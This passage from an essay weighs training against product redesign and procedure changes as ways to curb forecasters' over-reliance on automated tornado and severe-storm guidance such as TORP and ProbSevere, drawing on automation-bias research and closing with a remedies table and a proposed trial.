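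In both studies, people with more experience in the profession were better protected from bad guidance. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, radar skill probably protects forecasters from bad guidance at least as much as knowledge of machine learning does. An office that cuts radar practice to teach the theory of decision trees could make its forecasters rely on guidance less appropriately.

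Failures were also much more common in the experiments than they are likely to be on shift. The aid failed on 3 of 14 faults in the 2008 test, and the suggestions given to physicians contained errors in 3 of 6 cases. The product in the earlier example misleads on one storm in ten, in eight equally common ways, so each kind of failure would occur about once in 80 storms. A forecaster who handles 40 relevant storms a year may have to remember a lesson about side lobes for two years before needing it. None of the training experiments above tested retention over anything close to two years.

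Forecasters also get little feedback on failures that are rare. According to *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, laypeople's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. Mozannar and colleagues note that the effect of the stated accuracy faded quickly once people had watched the model perform. Forecasters see few tornadoes, so an accuracy figure taught in a lesson may influence them for longer. This makes it more important to teach the right figure and to say which storms it covers.

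The physicians also had more time, an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while a forecaster may have four or five for a storm. The review of complacency research found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A forecaster with several dangerous storms will probably check the guidance less than in a quiet training room, so results from unhurried experiments may be too optimistic. The review also found automation bias in teams, so a second person at the warning desk isn't a complete safeguard.

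Having several sources of evidence could help or hurt. The Berlin students could check the aid against independent measurements, just as a forecaster can check TORP against the velocity data. But nobody in these experiments had to decide whether two agreeing products were independent. The aid also diagnosed a single fault, either correctly or incorrectly, and practice at catching wrong diagnoses may not teach forecasters how much to adjust their own estimate when they see a probability of 55 percent.

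Finally, training can prepare people only for failures that somebody has already found. As *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out, people who use AI often work with unfamiliar kinds of data, for which its estimated performance may not hold. The 2008 experiment is discouraging here, because the students didn't extend their caution even to another function of the same aid. Forecasters who have learned some of TORP's failures may likewise be no better prepared for others.

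Of the methods tested, practice with realistic failures seems the most likely to work for forecasters, because they already know how to check the guidance and mainly need the habit of doing it. Short written rules about visible warning signs are also promising. General courses on AI have the weakest support. These are judgements about which results should transfer, and a trial with forecasters could overturn them.

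### The case for changing the product instead

Karstens and colleagues describe a rare case in which both training and redesign were used on the same problem. In 2016, forecasters often edited a storm outline while the software was controlling it, and the software discarded their changes when they issued the forecast. Training partly solved the problem that year. In 2017, the developers removed the editing controls from the software-controlled mode, which solved the problem completely and required little training.

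The sixfold rise in the use of suggested probabilities also followed a change in the product. A redesign also reaches everyone, including new staff and those who missed the lesson. If 2,000 forecasters each spend five minutes a year learning to notice that TORP has lost some of its inputs, the training takes about 167 hours a year in total. Adding a warning beside the probability would take the developers some time, but only once, and the warning would still be there on a busy night.

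But a fault in an editing menu is much easier to fix than a misleading probability. If the software could reliably recognise side-lobe contamination, the developers would presumably use that to correct the probability. Added displays can also do harm. In Mozannar and colleagues' multiple-choice task, people who had received no lesson did worse when the screen recommended whether to rely on the AI.

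### The case for changing the procedure

An office could also change when forecasters see the guidance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. Even physicians did this, especially when the AI's explanation came first.

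Looking at the radar first is easy when a forecaster has only one storm to deal with. On a busy shift, it conflicts with one of the best uses of these products, choosing which storm to examine next. A forecaster who picks a storm because ProbSevere gives it 70 percent has already seen the number before examining the storm. The mixed results of forcing people to judge first, described earlier, are another reason not to make it a rule on shift.

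Procedures also work only if people follow them. The Berlin students had a simple procedure, to check every diagnosis before accepting it, but those in the 2008 experiment looked at only about 60 percent of the relevant evidence on average. If an office adds a check to its procedures, its forecasters will probably still need to practise it.

### Where training is worth the money

The case for training is strongest when forecasters can see evidence of an error that is unavailable to the software, such as an airport gust that contradicts a low forecast probability. Offices can also start training immediately, whereas a new version of a product may take years. A few hours of practice may be worthwhile even if the only benefit is that forecasters make their first serious mistake on an archived storm instead of a live one.

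The strongest reason for caution is that none of the failure-practice experiments measured under-reliance. If a forecaster uses guidance on 200 storms a year and it is misleading for 20 of them, training that makes the forecaster 10 percentage points less likely to follow misleading guidance prevents two errors a year. If the training also makes the forecaster 1 percentage point more likely to reject sound guidance, it causes 1.8 errors a year on the other 180 storms. That cancels almost all of the benefit, unless the errors prevented are more serious than those caused. A course that does very well in an experiment on over-reliance could therefore be of almost no use on shift.

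An office can use different remedies for different failures. The table suggests which to use for some of the failures covered earlier.

| Problem | What developers could do | What forecasters should practise |
|---|---|---|
| TORP replaces missing data with averages | Show a warning beside the probability | Giving the velocity data more weight |
| Forecasters confuse a tornado now with one in the next hour | Print the time period beside the number | Very little |
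| ProbSevere merges two storms | Mark the merger on the trend graph | Checking data that don't depend on the outline |
| Side lobes cause a false high probability | Improve the filtering, which may take years | Recognising noisy velocities and weak echo beneath an intense core |
| A ground report contradicts a low probability | Little, unless the model can use the report | Looking for evidence that the model lacks |

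Developers should get the first two requests before anyone writes a long lesson about them. The last two deserve most of the practice time.

A trial could compare the remedies directly. Half of the forecasters would take the course, and half of each group would use a display with the added warnings. Every forecaster would count in both comparisons, so the trial would need few extra participants, provided the effect of the course didn't depend heavily on the display. The trial could also show whether the course still helps forecasters who have the improved display.
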